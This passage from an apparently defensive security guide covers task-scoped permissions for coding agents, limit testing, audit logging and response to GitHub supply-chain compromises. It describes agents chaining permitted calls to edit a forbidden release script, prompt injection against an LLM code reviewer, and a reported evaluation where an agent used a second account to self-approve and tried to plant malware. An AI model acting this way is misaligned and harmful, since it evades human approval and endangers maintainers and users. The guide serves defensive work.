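The repository's owner has also set a ceiling for all bug fixes. An agent may get permission to edit other files in `src` if the owner agrees, but may never edit the release script, workflow files or the ownership file. The harness then handles three calls as follows:

| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open a draft pull request from `fix-parser` to the main branch | Allowed | It matches the rule, including the draft setting |
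| Edit `scripts/release.sh` | Denied | It is above the ceiling, whatever reason the agent gives |
| Edit `src/tokenizer.py` | Needs a new grant | The bug turns out to start there, and the ceiling permits the edit with approval |

The harness should write the approval request for the third call from facts it can verify: the original task, the file and what the agent has already read. Parkinson and colleagues warn against using the agent's own explanation, which an attacker may have written. If the owner approves, the permission should cover only that file and expire when the task ends.

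Approvals also need rechecking after a delay. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives each approval a version number, and the system carrying out the action rejects the approval if the agent's authority has changed since it was issued. If the owner cancels the parser task while a push is waiting, the push should fail.

### Objections to permissions based on the task

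Critics can reasonably say that nobody knows in advance what a bug fix will involve. The CapScope tests partly support this, since two of the seven failed repairs went wrong because the initial policy left out a file the agent had to edit. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates were requests for more access, so such requests may be rare enough for a person to review. But office tasks are usually easier to predict than large code changes, and Bouras and colleagues expect omissions to be more common in long-running work.

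Some requirements can't go into a policy. A checker can enforce "edit only this file", but not "don't make the code harder to maintain", so reviewers still have to judge the code. Shajari points out more generally that writing down a requirement doesn't protect anything if the system can't reliably observe or enforce it.

A model may write a wrong policy, which Zhu and colleagues cite as a reason to calculate permissions instead. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* calls hand-written policies error-prone too. Sharma and colleagues reply that in a system that denies calls by default, most translation errors lead to an unnecessary question for the user rather than a breach. That is plausible for a payment, where the policy names an exact amount and recipient, but less convincing for code, because a model can easily allow a whole folder when the task needs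 one file. Bouras and colleagues name overly broad grants as one of two explanations for the attacks that still succeeded. A fixed ceiling on permissions, written by the repository's owner, limits the damage from a wrong policy, whether a model or a person wrote it.

The hardest objection to answer is that permitted calls can combine to cause harm. Under the parser policy, the agent may edit `src/parser.py` and run the tests. Because the tests run the parser's code, the agent could add code to the parser that changes the release script during testing. The checker would allow this because both calls are permitted. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that CapScope still needs a sandbox. The sandbox should make every file except `src/parser.py` read-only during tests, and the harness should check all changes against the editing rule before pushing them.

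Designers have proposed several broader remedies. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* adds a list of forbidden combinations to limits based on the agent's role and task. Other systems label data and track where it goes, so that private code can't end up in a public comment. A company could use Parisel's analysis to find where it most needs checks on individual calls. None of these fully solves the problem, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies limits on combined actions as one of the field's two main gaps.

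Finally, a strict policy may annoy people into granting more access. Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Parkinson and colleagues. Many of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope required confirmation between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. At the upper end, the prompts could become routine.

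Progent's results suggest that the checks still help when the approver accepts everything, at least on office tasks. A team can reduce prompts by grouping related requests and automatically refusing anything above the ceiling. If the same harmless request keeps coming up, the owner can add it to the standard policy for that type of task, after checking what else the change would let the agent do.

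## Testing the limits and responding to a compromise

The parser policy denies any edit to the release script, but a team can't tell from the policy alone whether the system enforces it. An administrator may have left the agent on a bypass list, or the rule may apply to a different branch. The team has to attempt the forbidden edit somewhere safe and see whether the system refuses it.

### A test plan with harmless changes

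The team sets up a test repository with the same rules as the real one, a second test project, and a deployment environment not connected to production. The test change adds one line to a text file. Every secret is a random dummy string that gives access to nothing but is easy to find if it turns up in a log.

| Principal | Attempted action | Expected refusal | Log entry that proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
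| Build agent | Approve a pull request that it opened | The code host rejects the approval and the merge stays blocked | The rejected request under the agent's name, and no approval on the pull request |
| Build agent | Lower the required approvals from one to zero | The code host denies permission and the rule still requires one | The denied request, and no change to the rule in the audit log |
| Deployment job | Deploy a commit that nobody approved | The job stops before it gets a cloud credential | The commit's identifier and the reason for refusal, and no token issued in the cloud log |
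| Job in test project A | Read test project B's dummy secret | The secret store denies the request | The denial, with the names of the job and the secret |
| Build agent | Read a file with a token that expired ten minutes ago | The service rejects the token as expired | The token's identifier, its expiry time and the rejection |

A service also refuses a request when the repository name is misspelled, so each test of a limit needs a matching action that should succeed. For example, a second person approves the same pull request, or the agent reads the same file with a fresh token. If that action fails too, the test is invalid. Some services don't log refused requests, so the test script should save each reply it receives.

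The team should first test the limits with a script that uses the agent's credentials. If the team instead asks the agent to approve its own change and the model declines, the team still won't know whether the agent's permissions would have blocked the approval. Afterwards, the team can repeat the tests with an agent that reads hostile text, as OpenAI recommends.

The self-approval test should also cover indirect routes, such as a workflow, a second bot or another account under the same control. The Hacker News (2026) reports that an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used a second account to vouch for its own work during an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. The agent spent 34 hours trying to get malware into a real open-source project. The project's maintainer closed the pull request.

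Researchers found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the 122 runs of that exercise. An agent that is testing limits therefore needs a network with no route to real systems.

A passed test covers only one route, under the settings in force that day. The team should compare the test repository's settings with those of the real repository, especially the bypass list. It should also repeat the tests whenever it adds an agent, changes a rule or installs a major update.

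### What the logs must connect

Logs should let an investigator trace any change in production back to the person who asked for it. The table shows the records for one redeployment.

| Link | Example | Usual source |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating person | Developer 214 | Login system |
| Agent | Deployment agent, runtime 7 | Authorization server |
| Task | Task 5521, redeploy checkout to the test environment | Delegation record |
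| Approval | Reviewer 88 approved commit 4e1a | Code host |
| Action | Pipeline run 903 requested the deployment | Pipeline log |
| Effect | Checkout changed from commit 9c07 to commit 4e1a | Cloud provider's log |

These records are stored in several systems, so they need shared identifiers. The task number can link the person, the agent and the pipeline run, and the commit identifier can link the approval to the effect. Investigators who have to match records by time alone will struggle when two agents work at the same moment.

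OpenAI's minimum list also includes the policy that applied and each decision to allow or refuse an action, so responders can tell attempts that a control blocked from those that succeeded. OpenAI advises storing references and decision records instead of every prompt in full, because prompts may contain private data.

The team should copy its logs to a system that neither the agent nor the pipeline can change. In September and October 2026, attackers in a campaign that Wiz named Gheist used stolen tokens to plant secret-stealing workflows, then deleted each run within seconds. According to Help Net Security's *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (2026), Wiz could still tell that the workflows had run in private repositories because GitHub's audit logs showed runs finishing and then disappearing, and Amazon's cloud logs showed the workflows taking on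 cloud roles.

### Elastic's detector for suspicious pipeline changes

A team can also try to catch a malicious workflow before it runs. In 2026 Elastic released an open-source tool, cicd-abuse-detector, that examines changes to pipeline files on GitHub, GitLab and Azure DevOps. It works in four stages:

1. When someone opens a pull request or pushes to a protected branch, the tool selects changed files that could affect the pipeline, such as workflows, package lists and editor settings. It examines up to 10,000 characters of changes per file. A single limit for the whole change would let an attacker push the dangerous part past the cut-off with harmless text.
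2. More than 50 text patterns and other checks look for known warning signs, such as a job that runs an outsider's code with access to secrets.
3. Anthropic's Claude receives the changes, the warning signs and information about the author, and returns a verdict with its severity and reasons.
4. The tool sends an alert and can block the pull request if the severity is high enough.

Elastic supplies 19 malicious example changes and four harmless ones, along with an automated test of every warning sign. It modelled the examples on specific incidents, so they show that the tool can recognise attacks its designers already knew about, but they are a weak basis for estimating error rates. Even if the tool cleared all four harmless examples, and they were a random sample of ordinary changes, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 53% at 95% confidence. On the same assumption about sampling,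 the tool could catch all 19 malicious examples and still miss up to 15% of attacks.

Four examples are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 10%. At that rate, a team that makes 40 pipeline changes a week would investigate about four harmless ones. A better trial would run the tool on several months of the team's past changes and count the alerts.

The tool can stop a pull request before the merge, but if an attacker pushes directly to a branch, the malicious workflow may start at the same time as the detector. On an unprotected branch, the standard set-up would not start the detector at all. The model also reads text that the attacker wrote, so its verdict is advisory and cannot replace an approval rule. Elastic itself lists an attack campaign that used prompt injection against code reviewers based on Claude.

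### The wfx-loot campaign

On 10 November 2026 an attacker began using stolen GitHub credentials. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* gives figures from Aikido, the security company that named the campaign wfx-loot. The attacker used 4,837 accounts to open probe pull requests in 61,764 repositories, an average of about 12.8 per account. Each probe proposed a harmless note, which showed the attacker whether the account could write to the repository. About one in six probes went to a repository that the account didn't own but could reach as a collaborator or a member of an organisation.

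The attacker put malware in far fewer repositories. SafeDep, which sells tools for securing software supply chains, counted 8,093 with malicious commits. *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that SafeDep checked only the main branches of public projects. Aikido first confirmed that the malware had run in 1,806 repositories, and Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* later counted about 1,970 confirmed runs. Help Net Security opens by claiming that the attacker pushed the malware into "tens of thousands" of repositories, but that figure better fits the number of repositories probed.

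Researchers haven't fully explained how the attacker obtained the accounts. The pipeline-security company StepSecurity traced some of the tokens to the GitHub app of the hosting company Fly.io. GitHub issued those tokens so the app could act for users who had connected their accounts. A team that lists only the tokens its developers created would miss them.

The malware collected the secrets that a pipeline job could reach, then used them to get into Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud accounts. The attacker usually reversed the malicious change within a minute and deleted the run with its logs, though *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026) describes one case in which the file stayed for four minutes. Afterwards the repository looked normal, and often the only trace in the run history was a missing run number. Aikido said 92% of the probes were still open, which suggests that most owners hadn't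 noticed them.

#### Why new secrets were not enough

The usual advice after a theft like this is to rotate secrets, which means replacing each one and cancelling the old version. This shuts out an attacker who relies on an old password or key, but it doesn't undo changes to a cloud account's rules about whom it trusts. wfx-loot could change those rules while it had access.

| What the attacker could add | Why rotation leaves it in place | How to remove it |
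|---|---|---|
| A trust rule that lets any Amazon cloud account use a role | The attacker can sign in from another account without any of the victim's secrets | Restore the rule so that it accepts only the intended accounts and jobs |
| A federated credential on a Microsoft Azure application | Workflows in the affected repository can sign in without a stored secret | Delete the added credential |
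| A new long-lived Amazon key | Replacing the existing keys doesn't cancel the new one | Delete the new key |

The Azure credential works only for workflows in the compromised repository. An attacker who loses write access to that repository can't readily use the credential, but one other stolen token may be enough to get back in. The Amazon trust rule is worse because the attacker no longer needs the repository.

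TecnoAndroid's *GitHub, 4.837 account violati per rubare segreti e chiavi cloud* (2026) notes that the malware could create lasting access only where its permissions allowed. A deployment role rarely needs permission to create keys or edit trust rules, so removing those permissions would have stopped the malware from doing either in many accounts.

Responders also have to find the added trust rules. A team that keeps a dated copy of its rules can compare it with the current ones in minutes. Without that copy, someone has to assess every rule in every cloud account that the affected workflows could reach.

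### GhostAction in 2025 and 2026

Many victims of wfx-loot had been attacked a month earlier in GhostAction, a campaign that had stolen pipeline secrets in September 2025 and returned in October 2026. In both years the attackers disguised their workflows as security improvements, but the scale was very different.

| | September 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub accounts compromised | 327 | About 1,900 |
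| Repositories | 817 | More than 30,000 |
| Secrets | 3,325 stolen | 3,174 targeted in public repositories |

The 2026 figures come from GitGuardian, according to The Hacker News. They measure what the attackers tried to take, so the similar totals in the last row don't mean the thefts were equally large. The attackers targeted about 16 repositories per account in 2026, compared with 2.5 in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos* (2026) reports that they hit repositories that had been inactive for a decade, which suggests that a program went through everything each account could access.

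The 2026 version also searched each repository's files and full history for credentials. Such a search can still find a password that was deleted from the current version of a file, so the team has to cancel the password.

Accounts affected by GhostAction in October 2026 were about 1,000 times as likely to be used in wfx-loot, according to the Russian report. In more than 100 repositories, the wfx-loot malware was inside workflow files that GhostAction had left behind. Aikido still thinks different attackers ran the two campaigns, because their tools and servers differed.

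The multiple probably exaggerates the effect of the first attack on the second, since most GitHub accounts have never had a credential stolen and both attackers may have bought the same stolen tokens. The leftover files are stronger evidence of poor recovery, because the malicious workflow was still in those repositories a month after the attack.

### How Trivy was compromised twice

The Trivy compromise shows what can happen when a team responds but misses something. Many companies run Trivy, an open-source security scanner, in pipelines that hold secrets. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, describes the compromise in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026).

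In late February 2026, attackers exploited a badly configured GitHub workflow and stole a privileged token. Unauthorised use of the token began at 12:01 UTC on 27 February, according to the lead maintainer's timeline, which is based on GitHub's audit logs and reproduced by Robert. BoostSecurity's *20 Days Later* (2026) found the token in at least 33 workflows across Aqua's open-source projects, so the theft gave the attackers access well beyond Trivy.

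Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced credentials, but it later found that it had missed some. On 19 March the attackers used the access they still had to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a GitHub action that runs Trivy in pipelines to malicious code. Companies that used a familiar version number ran the malware and then the normal scan, so their results looked ordinary.

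Aqua says it contained the attack in about three hours, but its own list of affected downloads shows that the malicious action was available until 05:40 UTC the next day, nine hours after the claimed containment. On 22 March the attackers returned, published more malicious versions and made internal Aqua repositories public.

Accounts differ slightly on how the access survived. Elastic attributes the second attack to tokens that were still valid weeks after the theft. Aqua also refers to credentials that were still valid, but doesn't identify them. According to the vulnerability record that Mondoo publishes, Aqua didn't revoke everything at once and took a few days to replace the credentials, so an attacker with one working token could have read the new secrets as they were created and kept access even after every credential was replaced.

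The maintainers later reset every credential. In *Trivy Security incident 2026-03-19 conclusion*, itaysk (2026) apologised for failing to protect the project's supply chain and to respond effectively. Normal releases resumed gradually. Aqua found no sign that the incident affected its commercial products, which it attributes to their separate repositories, pipelines and secrets. This is the company's own assessment, but it is consistent with what separation should achieve.

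Elastic says the attack exposed 33,000 secrets on nearly 7,000 machines. About four days after the March release, researchers at Sysdig saw identical malware in two GitHub workflows maintained by Checkmarx, another security company. According to The Hacker News (2026), the researchers believe the attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy. Some of those credentials may have worked for much longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gheist Attackers Stumble in Attempt to Abuse GitHub Tokens* reports that Wiz named the March compromise as one source of the tokens in Gheist, which Wiz had tracked since 15 September.

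### An order of response

These cases suggest an order for the response. Each step stops the attacker from undoing the next one.

1. **Stop running work.** Cancel the agent's tasks and pipeline jobs, and disable the triggers that would restart them. Save the logs before anyone can delete them, and withdraw any release already known to be malicious.
2. **Block new tokens.** Suspend the agent's identity and the cloud rules that give its jobs a role. Otherwise the attacker can replace each token as the team revokes it.
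3. **Revoke tokens and sessions.** Include browser sessions, connected apps and anything the agent passed to sub-agents. Cancel stolen secrets now, but don't put replacements where the attacker may still be able to read them.
4. **Remove added grants.** Look for new keys, trust rules, federated credentials, accounts and workflows. An attacker with a live session could add them again, so this step comes after revocation.
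5. **Rebuild the device and runner.** Start from a clean system, because malware on the old one could capture the next login.
6. **Check released artifacts.** Examine every package, program and version label published since the earliest possible intrusion.
7. **Restore access.** Create new, narrower credentials on the clean systems, and repeat the test plan before the agent returns to work.

The order separates cancelling a secret from replacing it. This is safer because new secrets may have leaked at Trivy when both were done at once, but it causes downtime, which teams like to avoid by doing both together. If a service can't stop, the team can create its replacement secret on a separate, clean system and give it only to that service.

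OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest affected authority so that useful work can continue. That suits an incident whose limits the team knows, such as one involving a single agent with one token. The Trivy team didn't know which credentials the attackers had, and its incomplete credential replacement led to a second compromise. A team that can't establish the limits of an incident should revoke everything the compromised principal could reach. It can start with the inventory of the developer's device and the trace of the agent's reach.

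The list should include people who have left. CrowdSec, a French security company, kept an employee's GitHub access open after he left. His laptop had been infected in an attack that began on 11 May 2026, and on 22 May an attacker used his account to copy about 170 private repositories, according to The Hacker News.

Companies that use a compromised tool also need to disable access before they investigate which secrets were lost. When Trivy's second compromise became public, the Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) said that only a small number of the foundation's projects used the Trivy action. The foundation's teams disabled access without waiting to learn which projects had lost secrets.

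Responders should also agree in advance on a private place to talk. ramimac (2026) records that 96 spam accounts flooded the public discussion of the Trivy attack within about 30 seconds, burying the technical messages.

#### Checking what has already been released

A release can be compromised even when its source code is clean. The Hacker News reports that in October 2026 an attacker used a contributor's account to replace the download files on five existing releases of OVHcloud's command-line tool, leaving the source code, version label and build pipeline untouched. Comparing the files with a trusted build would have exposed the change, which a code review would have missed.

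A valid signature isn't enough to show that a release is safe either. Trend Micro describes an attacker who triggered the elementary-data project's release pipeline, which then signed and published a malicious package as if it were genuine. The signature proved which pipeline had built the package, but the attacker had controlled what the pipeline built. So a team has to check the approval behind each release and rebuild from an approved commit where it can.

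Restoring access before this check can restart the attack. The Hacker News reported in May 2026 that attackers had redirected every version label of actions-cool/issues-helper, a GitHub action for managing issues, to malicious code that month. GitHub disabled the repository, but it became accessible again on 16 September. Its labels still pointed to the malicious code, so workflows that used them began running the malware again. GitHub then disabled the repository a second time.

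### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. Ending a task may leave a token valid in another service, and revoking a token doesn't stop work that has already begun. A hypothetical incident shows how much exposure remains when responders perform only one of these operations.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:50 | A deployment agent gets a cloud token that lasts 60 minutes |
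| 13:52 | An attacker who controls the agent copies the token, along with a login session that can request more 60-minute tokens until 17:00 |
| 13:54 | The attacker adds a trust rule for an outside cloud account |
| 13:55 | The agent starts a 30-minute data export, which the cloud provider runs without checking the token again |
| 14:00 | The team discovers the compromise and responds |

Assume that each action takes effect immediately, and leave the trust rule aside for now.

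| Response at 14:00 | What the attacker still has |
|---|---|
| Stop the agent and the export only | Cloud access until 18:00, when the last renewed token expires |
| Stop both and revoke the copied token, but leave the session able to request more | Cloud access until 18:00, because the session can request a replacement at once |
| Stop both and block new tokens, but don't revoke the copied one | Cloud access until 14:50 |
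| Block new tokens and revoke existing ones, but don't stop the export | Data from the export until 14:25 |
| Do all of these | No access through the token, the session or the export |

The second response leaves the attacker with four hours of access, even though the agent has stopped and the stolen token no longer works. Blocking new tokens reduces that to 50 minutes, even if the team forgets to revoke the stolen one.

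The trust rule added at 13:54 remains in place after all five responses. It is part of the cloud account's settings, so it doesn't expire, and the attacker can use it to return the next day or the next month. Only the fourth step in the response order removes it.

Real systems may also take longer than the example to cut off access, because some services accept a signed token until it expires without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked. A token that the team revokes at 14:00 may still work until 14:50 unless the team also blocks it at the service.

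A team can measure these delays in the test repository. It gives a test agent a dummy secret, starts a harmless long-running job and adds an unexpected trust rule that grants access only to an empty test account. Responders who don't know about the rule then follow their plan while a script keeps trying the old token and requesting new ones. The team records when each kind of attempt first fails and whether anyone finds the rule. If the old token still works 20 minutes after the responders declare the incident contained, the team needs to fix its revocation process before it gives a real agent the same access.
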